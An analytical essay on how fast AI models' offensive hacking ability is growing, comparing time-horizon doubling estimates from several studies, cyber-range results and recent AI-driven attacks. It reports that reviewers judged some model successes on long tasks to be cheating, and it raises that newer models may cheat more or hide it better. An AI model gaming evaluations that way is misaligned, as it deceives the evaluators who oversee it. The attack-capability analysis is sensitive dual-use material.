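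A thirtyfold error is hard to believe, but a tenfold one is more plausible than it sounds. The range of CyBashBench times in *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* (2026) starts 5 times higher than the pilot's and ends 11 times higher, although the two studies may not have used the same commands. With the pilot's human times, a single line with a doubling time of five months also fitted the whole period from 2019 to 2025 fairly well. Properly timing a random sample of the terminal commands would settle much of this, and it would be quick because each command takes a few minutes at most.

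### Reasons to expect faster growth

Part of the acceleration is probably real. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem in writing before answering. In the Lyptus study, o3 and the later OpenAI and Anthropic models can do this in a way that the two 2024 models cannot. This helps with hacking tasks because the solver has to guess what the weakness is, test the guess and revise it.

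*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* provides some evidence that written reasoning contributed to the speed-up. It uses 43 benchmarks from different fields to test models that must answer without writing out any reasoning. Under this restriction, frontier models such as GPT-5.5 have a time horizon of about three minutes, and the frontier horizon has doubled only about once a year since 2019. The benchmarks are not hacking tasks, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those of Lyptus. But a yearly doubling is close to the 13 months calculated above for the period before 2024, as one would expect if reasoning and tool use caused most of the later speed-up.

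Developers have also trained recent models on long tasks in which the model runs commands, reads the results and corrects its mistakes, much as it does in the Lyptus tests. Peters collected examples of fast improvement in 2025. GPT-5 scored 40% on CVE-Bench at its release in August, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 80% in November. On OpenAI's own capture-the-flag tasks, the score rose from 27% to 76%.

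These comparisons are useful here because they don't depend on estimates of human time, but the gains they show seem almost too large. On a success curve with a steepness of 0.6, going from 40% to 80% at a fixed task length means the time horizon doubled three times in about three and a half months, which is faster than any trend in this field. Training aimed at this kind of work probably explains some of the jump, and CVE-Bench's lenient grading may explain more of it.

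This kind of training makes it hard to say what counts as a real acceleration. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on LessWrong, argues that a developer who wanted to overtake the leaders could collect prompts about cybersecurity and machine learning and train a model on them. METR's original set had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most at the time, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a time horizon considerably. A model trained this way really would be better at such tasks, though not necessarily at others, and an attacker could use the improvement.

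Cheating is a more obvious source of false progress. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on METR's tasks of more than eight hours to be illegitimate. If newer models cheat more often or hide it better, any cheating that reviewers miss will make growth look faster than it is.

METR's software results show the same acceleration as the Lyptus study. The doubling time is 196 days for models released since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. This agreement gives the Lyptus result some support because METR used different tasks and has far more human timing data. However, METR also found that the choice of tasks can easily change the slope. When it expanded its task set from 170 to 228, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The time horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%,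 while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

The acceleration is probably real, since it has a plausible cause and appears in both sets of tasks. Its size is much less certain. A doubling time of either five or seven months since 2024 would not be surprising.

### A curve that levels off

An exponential trend is not the only curve that fits this kind of data. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's software results are just as consistent with growth that is about to level off. They took the 15 models that METR counted as state of the art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and fitted an S-shaped curve to their time horizons:

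h = γ ÷ (1 + e^(−(δ₁ × d + δ₂)))

The constant γ is the time horizon's ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the speed and timing of the rise. Growth looks exponential at first. The time horizon gains the most minutes per month at the midpoint, where it is half the ceiling, and then grows more slowly. The best fit put the midpoint at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

The paper's second model separates the abilities of the underlying language model from those added by training it to reason. It gives each an S-curve and multiplies the two, assuming that reasoning boosts whatever the underlying model can already do. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several such curves, spaced out in time, keeps growing roughly exponentially until the last one passes its midpoint. Exponential progress would then come from a series of separate breakthroughs and would end when they stopped. In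 the fit, the curve for the underlying models passed its midpoint in November 2024, and the curve for reasoning would pass its midpoint in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then levels off.

The single S-curve fits the 15 time horizons with a typical error of about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential, but the comparison favours the S-curve. Ge and colleagues fitted it and measured the errors in plain minutes, so the newest models' horizons almost entirely determined the result. METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, which gives the five years of earlier growth full weight. The S-curve also has three adjustable constants, while the exponential has two. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not rigorous, and they present levelling off as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast.

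Later results count strongly against the single S-curve. The curve's ceiling is twice its midpoint value, which puts it at roughly 200 minutes, since METR's original tasks gave o3 a time horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and xAI's Grok 4 one of 109 minutes in July. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 289 minutes on the same tasks. METR published a result for that model in December 2025, before the paper came out, but the model is not among the paper's 15. The result was too uncertain to refute the curve, because its confidence interval started at 110 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours on the enlarged set of tasks, more than three times the ceiling. Even the lower estimates for that model, seven or eight hours, are about double the ceiling.

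METR says it does not fit S-curves to its data because, until growth visibly slows, only the left side of the curve is available, and small changes in the data lead to very different ceilings. Leaving out Claude Opus 4.5 may have been enough to cause such a difference.

The two-part model is harder to test, because it predicts a slowdown only after July 2026. METR's series ended in May with Claude Mythos Preview, as Nguyen and Fithian note, and by then METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. The model's forecast for the months before the slowdown was probably also too low. GPT-5.1 Codex Max had a time horizon of 173 minutes in November 2025, which would grow to about six hours by July 2026 if it doubled every seven months. Claude Opus 4.6 already had twice that in February. The change of tasks explains some of the difference, but hardly all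 of it.

The idea behind the two-part model is useful even if its dates turn out to be wrong. If reasoning was a single large improvement on top of slower progress, the 5.7-month trend could end once developers had got most of the gains from reasoning, and growth would then return to roughly its earlier rate rather than plateau. The Lyptus data show no sign of this by February 2026, since the two newest models are above even the faster line.

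In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss found that four curve shapes, including one that levels off, fitted METR's recent data equally well but gave very different forecasts. Fitting more curves to the same points therefore won't settle which shape is right. The Lyptus tasks are also too short to show how far much stronger models had improved, so measured progress could level off even if real progress continued.

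### From February to December 2026

Ten months separate the release of Claude Opus 4.6 from early December 2026. Starting from its time horizon of 3.2 hours, the two rates give

3.2 × 2^(10 ÷ 5.7) ≈ 11 hours

3.2 × 2^(10 ÷ 9.8) ≈ 6.5 hours

This is arithmetic, not a forecast. It assumes that growth continued at one of two past rates, though nothing in the fit explains why it should. It also starts from a model above both trend lines, so starting from the lines would give lower figures. If the 3.2-hour figure is off by a factor of two, so is everything calculated from it, and the faster rate would give anything from about 5 to 22 hours.

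The meaning of the result is also uncertain, because eleven hours is well beyond the longest tasks in the study. Nguyen and Fithian point out that nobody knows whether, beyond the lengths already tested, tasks keep getting steadily harder for AI as they take humans longer. If 10-hour hacking tasks are only a little harder for models than 5-hour ones, time horizons could jump without much gain in skill. If they are much harder, time horizons could stop growing while models keep improving.

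The projection also assumes the same budget of two million tokens. With ten million, GPT-5.3 Codex already had a time horizon of nearly 11 hours. One new measurement could not show which of the two rates had held, because the projections differ by a factor of 1.7, less than the usual error in a single time horizon.

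## How the result compares with other measurements

A doubling time is more credible if other groups find a similar one using different tasks. AISI has measured time horizons for hacking, METR has measured them for software, and Epoch AI has combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. None of this work was designed to replicate the Lyptus study, so differences in tasks, period or method could explain a different result, as could the models' rate of improvement.

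### A second set of hacking tasks

AISI's measurement is the closest match to Lyptus's. Its tasks are self-contained exercises in skills such as reverse engineering, web exploitation and cryptography. AISI had 96 of them by July 2026, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The easiest are for people with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest are for experts with more than ten years in the field. Only 8 of the 70 tasks AISI uses for comparisons over time are at the hardest level. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, compared with about 6.8 hours in the Lyptus study.

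In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months, at both 50% and 80% success. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months at 80% success, for models released since late 2024. It published both figures in May. The estimated yearly growth rose from a factor of 2.8 to a factor of 5.9.

AISI describes this as an acceleration, but progress can hardly have sped up that much in three months. Suppose both trends began in September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model. The slower rate would have produced about 1.8 doublings by November 2025, and the faster rate 3.6 by February. For both estimates to be right, the time horizon would have had to grow more than threefold between those months. More likely, the November estimate of the growth rate was too low or covered an earlier period as well. AISI gives no start date for that estimate and says its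 older estimates relied on even fewer models than the February one.

The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out, but this check doesn't test the effect of adding new models. The change from 8 months to 4.7 better shows how far such an estimate can move when a few new models come out.

The two studies also roughly agree on how capable the models were. AISI gives Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes. Lyptus did not test that model, but counting back from Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon of 3.2 hours, at one doubling every 5.7 months, gives just under two hours for September. If the 80% time horizon is a fifth of that, a fraction borrowed from software tasks, it is about 23 minutes. The 7-minute difference from AISI's figure is smaller than could be expected from an estimate that relies on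 a different kind of task.

### Why 4.7 months and not 5.7

The different starting dates could explain the whole gap. Lyptus's faster trend begins with Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, six months before the first reasoning model, while AISI's begins with the reasoning models. Suppose the hacking time horizon was still doubling only every 13 months until September 2024, the rough rate calculated earlier for the years before 2024, and then every 4.7 months until February 2026:

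6.3 months ÷ 13 ≈ 0.5 doublings

16.8 months ÷ 4.7 ≈ 3.6 doublings

23.1 months ÷ 4.1 doublings ≈ 5.6 months per doubling

The calculation gives almost exactly Lyptus's figure of 5.7 months. The close match is partly luck, because the calculation uses only the end points and an uncertain early rate. But it shows that AISI and Lyptus could have seen the same progress and reported different doubling times.

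The success threshold probably matters less. AISI's November estimate was the same at both thresholds, and METR's software trends were nearly the same, though a modest steepening of the success curves could account for the gap. The token budgets were also similar.

Errors in the human times are harder to rule out as an explanation for the gap. Between spring 2024 and February 2026, the Lyptus trend covers a little under four doublings. At one doubling every 4.7 months, the same period would contain about 0.8 more doublings. The two doubling times would therefore agree if Lyptus's times for its longest tasks were about 1.7 times too short compared with its times for 15-minute tasks, or if AISI's times had the opposite error. Individual estimates can easily be off by that much. According to METR's note on modelling choices, about 80% of the estimated human times in its data are within a factor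 of four of the true value. But the errors would have to be consistent across the long tasks to explain the gap.

A one-month difference is therefore no reason to think that either study made a mistake. The agreement gives some support to both estimates because AISI used its own tasks and experts, but the support is weaker because the two studies tested many of the same models.

### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

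Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared in April 2026, the month Lyptus published its study. Both models' results were well above AISI's 4.7-month trend and the older 8-month one. In July, AISI called them some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing in 2023.

AISI could not determine how large the jumps were, because the models could solve nearly all of its tasks. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks, which take experts at least eight hours, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the token limit.

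Without failures on the long tasks, a time horizon of 20 hours fits the results about as well as one of 200 hours. AISI could still put a lower limit on the newest models' time horizons, but the upper limits were too high to rule out much.

Six tasks do not give a very firm lower limit either. A model that can solve 80% of all hacking tasks of this length, and always fails the rest, would solve all six tasks in a random set about 26% of the time. A model that can solve only 60% would do so about 5% of the time. The perfect score is therefore strong evidence that Claude Mythos Preview can solve more than half of such tasks, but weak evidence that it can solve more than 80%. AISI warns that a bigger sample might contain long tasks that are harder or easier for models.

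AISI left open whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, and its July post does not give a new doubling time. In December, two newer models solved AISI's hardest cyber range, as KBY Technologies reported in *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded with a blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The newer models' success is good evidence that progress continued, but a doubling time cannot be calculated from a result on one range.

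### Software tasks

METR's figures for software come from Time Horizon 1.1, the enlarged set of 228 tasks that METR introduced in January 2026. The doubling time is 6.5 months (196.5 days) since 2019, 4.3 months (130.8 days, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days) since 2023, and 2.9 months since 2024. METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so the trend since 2019 combines their old time horizons with the new ones for other models.

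Lyptus found slower growth in hacking ability than has been measured for writing software, over both of the periods that can be compared. The doubling time since 2019 is 9.8 months for hacking and 6.5 for software, and since 2024 it is 5.7 months for hacking and 2.9 for software. AI may have improved more slowly at hacking, but the figures for individual models give some reason to doubt that the difference is so large.

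GPT-2 had a time horizon of about 2 seconds on METR's software tasks and 30 seconds on Lyptus's hacking tasks. Claude Opus 4.6's horizons were about 12 hours on software and 3.2 hours on hacking. GPT-2's horizon was therefore 15 times longer on hacking than on software, while Claude Opus 4.6's was almost four times shorter. GPT-2 could barely write a working command, so it probably had no special talent for hacking. More likely, Lyptus's times for terminal commands are too long, or the commands were unusually easy for tasks of that length. The tenfold correction considered earlier would bring Lyptus's long-run doubling time to 6.6 months, practically the same as METR's.

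METR's doubling time of 2.9 months since 2024 may in turn exaggerate the growth in software. On the new tasks, METR gives GPT-4o (May 2024) a time horizon of 5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) a time horizon of 320 minutes. That is six doublings in about 18 months, but about 2.6 of them were between 5 and 30 minutes, in the nearly flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found. If the models had crossed that stretch instantly, the other 3.4 doublings would have taken 5.4 months each. This correction is too large, because the models must have spent some time on that stretch, but it shows how much a doubling time can depend on where the models start.

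METR also made these January estimates before it removed the penalty on steep success curves, which had inflated the time horizons of the strongest models. AISI found a much smaller difference between software and hacking when it analysed METR's data in roughly the same way as its own. Starting with OpenAI's o1-preview, the time horizon at 80% success doubled every 4.2 months for software and every 4.7 months for hacking. Adding Claude Mythos Preview shortened the software doubling time to 4.0 months.

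METR's tasks are mainly in software engineering and machine learning, but some are in cybersecurity. Software engineering and hacking also share a few skills, such as reading unfamiliar code and finding out why a program crashes. One would therefore expect similar trends, so the similarity is only modest evidence that the Lyptus tasks measured hacking well.

### Twelve hours and 3.2 hours

METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours, then corrected it to about 12 hours. The corrected estimate is 3.7 times the model's time horizon in the Lyptus study, and the estimate from METR's private tasks alone is 2.2 times the Lyptus figure.

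Some of the gap between the Lyptus and METR results probably reflects a real difference in ability, since a failed attack gives little feedback. But Lyptus's token budget was also tight, as the 10.5-hour result for GPT-5.3 Codex shows, while METR checks whether the models it tests had enough tokens.

The human times also came from different groups of people. METR's contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average, and METR says that those who attempted software tasks had more experience than those who attempted machine learning or cybersecurity tasks. Lyptus planned to match tasks to its experts' skills, which would shorten the human times and therefore every model's time horizon.

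*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, which METR's method treats as exactly known. An error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would lengthen or shorten the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. Taking account of failed human attempts made them 28% to 47% longer. An error of that first size could reduce the gap between software and hacking from a factor of 3.7 to 1.6, before any allowance for token budgets. So the comparison does not establish that Claude Opus 4.6 is several times better at software than at hacking.

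The doubling times changed much less, by under 10% in every version of the analysis that ErnestScribbler tried. The analysis could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, which would make growth look slower than it was. Lyptus could have the same problem if its best experts handled the attacks on real software.

### Estimates up to November 2026

METR ran out of sufficiently hard tasks at about the same time as AISI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already describes the enlarged task set as nearly saturated. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, along with its 16-hour warning, but it had no time horizon for GPT-5.5.

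In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Its main figures are taken here from a news report, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information. According to that report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks that frontier models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The task set now includes much longer tasks. If a working week means 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra's time horizon is more than three times the 12 hours of Claude Opus 4.6, but the comparison is loose because the tasks changed.

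The table lists the doubling times in order of date, with METR's figures converted from days into months.

| Source | Domain | Success threshold | Models released | Doubling time | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, pilot | Hacking | 50% | 2019 to mid-2025 | About 5 months | Mid-2025 |
| AISI | Hacking | 50% and 80% | Start not given | 8 months | November 2025 |
| METR, Time Horizon 1.1 | Software | 50% | Since 2019 | 6.5 months | January 2026 |
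| METR, Time Horizon 1.1 | Software | 50% | Since 2023 | 4.3 months | January 2026 |
| METR, Time Horizon 1.1 | Software | 50% | Since 2024 | 2.9 months | January 2026 |
| AISI | Hacking | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | February 2026 |
| Lyptus, quoted by Clark | Hacking | 50% | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | April 2026 |
| Lyptus, quoted by Clark | Hacking | 50% | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | April 2026 |
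| AISI, using METR's data | Software | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months, or 4.0 with Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 |
| METR, reported by Faisal | Software | Not given | Not given | About 3.6 months | November 2026 |

Lyptus's 5.7 months is the longest doubling time among the estimates that begin in 2024. If it is wrong, the other measurements suggest that it is more likely to be too long than too short. But the ten results in the table are not all independent. Four use METR's data from Time Horizon 1.1, and the same few OpenAI and Anthropic models strongly influenced nearly every recent trend. If those developers had found ways to make their models better at tests than at real work, all the estimated doubling times would be too short.

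### An index of hacking benchmarks

Epoch AI's index, published in June 2026, places models and benchmarks on a common scale of ability and difficulty instead of using human task times. A model can therefore have a score without being run on every benchmark. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the best models' scores since early 2025 and measured how far ahead of it each new model was. Claude Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

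These results agree with AISI's finding that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both above the trend, and they help explain why some people saw little difference between the two. An early version of Mythos Preview was about level with GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Several of the benchmarks people used to compare the models were also nearly saturated, so the stronger version could score only slightly higher.

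Epoch AI's index is only partly independent of Lyptus's measurement. Its scores for InterCode-CTF and NL2Bash come from Lyptus's own runs. It also uses Cybench, CyberGym, CVE-Bench and a selection of NYU CTF puzzles, so it includes six of Lyptus's seven benchmarks in some form. It draws on AISI's hacking tasks and cyber ranges too, so it partly repeats AISI's evidence.

This overlap probably had little effect on the result for Claude Mythos Preview. Lyptus did not test that model, and Epoch AI says much of its lead came from AISI's ranges and three benchmarks that Lyptus did not use. ExploitBench and ExploitGym give a model a known flaw and test how far it can get towards running its own code on the target. SCONE-Bench has 405 smart contracts (programs that control money on the Ethereum blockchain) that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. All three require more than CyberGym, where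 the model only has to make a program crash. The biggest gains of spring 2026 may therefore have been in a skill that the Lyptus tasks hardly measured.

Lyptus's trend allows a rough conversion from a lead in months to a time horizon. At one doubling every 5.7 months, a model that is 7 months ahead has a time horizon about 2.3 times longer than expected, and the interval of 3 to 13 months corresponds to a factor of 1.4 to 4.9. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 3.2 hours, the trend would have reached about 4.1 hours by April. Claude Mythos Preview would then have a time horizon of 9.6 hours, with a range of 6 to 20. The upper half of that range fits better with the model's perfect score on AISI's longest tasks. Most of the range is beyond the longest Lyptus tasks.

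## What the trend says about real attacks and about open-weight models

An attack on a company involves much more than a self-contained exercise like those Lyptus used. The attacker has to choose a target, get in, move between machines, avoid detection and steal or damage something. The study's web summary acknowledges that its results cover only bounded parts of this work. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (2025), a review of 16 papers, also warns that capture-the-flag puzzles may not fully represent penetration testing, in which specialists attack a client's systems to find weaknesses.

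### From one task to a whole attack

Suppose an attack takes ten steps and a model has a 50% chance of completing each step at the first attempt. Its chance of completing all ten without a retry is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. If nobody is watching, the model can keep retrying and may well get through. Defenders make every retry risky. If p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, d is the chance that defenders notice it, and the attack ends as soon as they do, then

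chance of completing a step = p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d))

| Chance that defenders notice an attempt | Chance of completing ten steps, at 50% success per attempt | The same, at 80% success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 88% |
| 5% | 37% | 53% |
| 20% | 1.7% | 6.6% |

On a success curve with a steepness of 0.6, raising the success rate from 50% to 80% on tasks of the same length takes 2.3 doublings, or about 13 months at Lyptus's faster rate. At a 5% risk of detection, those 13 months of progress raise the chance of a complete attack from 37% to 53%. Cutting the risk to 1% instead raises the chance from 37% to 82%, without any improvement in the success rate. How well models avoid detection may therefore matter more than the time horizon, which doesn't measure it. The calculation treats attempts as independent, which favors the model.

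Leaving out the choice of target has the opposite effect. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists advantages for both sides. Defenders design and observe their own networks, and attackers have to get past every layer. But attackers choose whom to strike and when, and they need only one success. If an attack has a 1.7% chance of working against any one organisation, an attacker who tries it on a hundred has a more than 80% chance of succeeding at least once. Criminals who will take any victim therefore need much less skill than a spy agency after one particular company's secrets.

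Detecting an attack also doesn't always stop it. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, ran the same trial attack on two critical infrastructure organisations at once, using human attackers. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) reports that one security team took infected machines off the network within 2 to 20 minutes. The other did not respond at all, and the attackers read its email to check whether anyone had noticed them. In both organisations, the attackers still took over the whole Windows network and reached the most sensitive systems. Active defenders make an attack harder, but an attack that succeeds in a test without them might still succeed against them.

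### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

Cyber ranges come closest to testing a whole attack. "The Last Ones", one of AISI's ranges, simulates a corporate network with about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

In May 2026 AISI reported that a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Claude Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The newer checkpoint also completed "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

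A model can complete most steps of an attack and still rarely finish it, because small differences in reliability add up over a long chain. A model that gets through 90% of steps completes a 32-step chain about 3% of the time, while one that gets through 99% completes it 72% of the time. Six successes in ten attempts correspond to about 98.4% per step, counting any recovery from a mistake as a success. That figure is only an average, since some steps are much harder than others.

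Mythos Preview's result is roughly what its place on the trend would suggest. The conversion from Epoch AI's index gave it a time horizon of 9.6 hours, and a curve with a steepness of 0.6 predicts a 35% chance of success on a 20-hour task. There is about a one in eleven chance that a model with that success rate would succeed in at least six of ten attempts, so the result is compatible with the prediction. The range also allowed up to 100 million tokens, 50 times Lyptus's budget. The results don't suggest that having to chain the steps together made the work much harder for Mythos Preview than its length alone would, but two ranges are very little evidence.

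Both ranges make the attack much easier. The model starts with access to a network in which experts planted weaknesses. Nobody responds to the intrusion, there are no defensive tools, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alerts. AISI says its results do not show how these abilities would carry over to defended real-world systems.

### Zero Energy

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, removes some of these advantages. It simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in.

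The model's goal was to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. The table uses figures from Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
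| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated technical fault stopped a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra early. The five hours in the headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, is the time of the fastest single run, which cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve runs are good evidence of reliability on this range, since even a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve only about one time in twenty.

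Three conditions made the test easier than a real attack on such a company. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking. The network had automated protection on its machines but no security team to investigate alerts and respond. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking through other machines, which the test was meant to require. They still had no login details, but Thesis9 reports that AISI compares their position to that of an attacker who already has a foothold. The setup error matters most for judging whether the models could have got in from outside. AISI plans to test attacks from outside and attacks from a foothold separately in the next version.

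Zorz lists other limitations. One Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems. A bigger, messier network is harder to navigate but usually has more weak points, so this difference could have made the test easier or harder than a real attack. AISI regards the result as a minimum for what the models can do, since larger budgets or human guidance could improve it.

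Despite these conditions, Zero Energy is stronger evidence about real attacks than the time horizons are. Given only a goal, the models found a way through a network that experts had tried to secure. According to Zorz, they formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. However, these results do not give the models a time horizon. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range, but Thesis9 points out that this does not measure how long a human would need to attack it.

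The jump from no successes to a perfect record probably exaggerates the progress between GPT-5.6 Sol and the Astra models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports less dramatic, though still large, gains over GPT-5.6 Sol on several other sets of tasks. The success rate on multi-stage scenarios rose from 27% to 59%. On challenges that use real software and hardware, it rose from 14% to 63% at the easy level, 15% to 30% at medium and 17% to 39% at hard. Neither model solved any challenge at the highest level, "elite". When an attack requires every stage to succeed, gains of this size can raise its success rate from zero to 100%.

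The safeguards also limit what the public can do with these models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests designed to trick a model into helping with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve. OpenAI also monitors accounts, so an attacker who keeps trying risks losing access.

### Novices and coding agents

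Two studies by RAND, a US research institute, suggest that how people use a model can matter as much as the model's ability. In the first, novices and more technical users, some with a security background, had eight hours to work on capture-the-flag challenges with help from the best chatbots of August 2025. The help made no statistically significant difference, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges.

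In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models run commands. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no real security knowledge, and people stepped in only to deal with programs that had stopped responding.

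The growth in time horizons can explain only part of this change. The August 2025 chatbots and Claude Opus 4.6 are about six months apart, which is roughly one doubling at Lyptus's faster rate. One doubling would not normally take success on the hard challenges from almost none to all of them. Letting the model act for itself, instead of advising a person who might misunderstand the advice or give up, probably mattered more. Lyptus measured models that could run commands, so its time horizons were never a good guide to what a novice could do with a chatbot, but they are a better guide now that novices can use agents.

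The second study did not test novices. Sperisen and colleagues ran the agent themselves and concluded that anyone who could install it would get the same result. That seems reasonable for these challenges, but choosing a victim and dealing with a network that behaves unexpectedly may still take knowledge. In at least one case, a model also used progress that another model had already made on the target, which saved time and money and may partly explain the low total cost.

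### Attacks since September 2026

In November 2026 the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks", ready-made programs that let AI models look for weaknesses and exploit them with little human involvement. Developers intended many of these programs for security testing. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers apparently used such a framework to compromise the European Commission in October, and that the FBI has warned of its use by both criminals and state-sponsored groups.

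The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, as quoted by its chief technology officer, Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, says that none of the weaknesses are new and that the agents' tools offer nothing a typical attacker would lack. The change is in speed, persistence and cost. Some victims temporarily lost services. Others had systems compromised, which gave the attackers a base for further work by agents or people.

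These attacks depend much more on repeating short tasks cheaply than on long time horizons. Finding a forgotten password or an unprotected service may take an expert minutes. On the illustrative curve, Claude Opus 4.6 already succeeds on 86% of 24-minute tasks. Another doubling of its time horizon would raise this to 92%, which hardly matters to an attacker who can try thousands of targets. The number of such attacks is more likely to depend on the price of running models and the availability of frameworks, and the 5.7-month doubling time is not a forecast of how fast that number will grow.

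The NCSC also finds the attacks noisy and easy to detect, though it warns that future frameworks may be stealthier. Its evidence is unavoidably biased, because it knows only about incidents that somebody detected. According to Martin, the agency says good ordinary security practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen.

A week after the NCSC's account, AISI reported original security research by the Astra models. The two findings are compatible because the NCSC describes attackers using cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones, while AISI tested two of the strongest closed models without safeguards.

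### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws first. AISI notes that defenders have reported significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with recent models, and Sperisen and colleagues object that testing only attacks leaves out this benefit. If AI doubled the length of tasks both sides could complete, the balance between them might not change. Defenders also have the source code, can test their systems without hiding, and have to fix a flaw only once to protect everyone who installs the patch.

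But a defender has to fix nearly every flaw. Suppose a system has 20 serious flaws and an attacker has a 30% chance of finding each one. The attacker will almost certainly find at least one. If the defender repairs 18 of them, the attacker still has a 51% chance of finding at least one of the other two. Finding flaws faster therefore doesn't help defenders much unless they can repair them quickly enough to keep up.

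Defenders also have less freedom to let AI act alone. The summary of the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* says that defenders cannot use AI in the way attackers can, though there is much they can do. One reason is that a defending agent that shuts down the wrong server could stop a hospital or a bank from working, while an attacking agent that gets a command wrong wastes only a few cents' worth of tokens.

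Martin reports that David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defence is not yet mature enough to rely on. That assessment could change as autonomous defence matures. Current attacks mostly exploit familiar weaknesses, so many organisations could reduce their risk a lot without any AI.

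### GLM-5 and the 5.7-month lag

Clark quotes Lyptus's estimate that the open-weight model GLM-5 trailed the closed frontier by 5.7 months, meaning that the closed frontier was at GLM-5's level 5.7 months earlier. This lag happens to equal the doubling time, but it could have been shorter or longer without changing the doubling time.

The two together give the gap in time horizons:

closed time horizon ÷ open-weight time horizon = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

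When the lag and the doubling time are both 5.7 months, the open-weight time horizon is half the closed one on the trend. The same lag means a larger gap in time horizon when the frontier moves faster. The table shows how many times longer the closed horizon is than the open-weight one.

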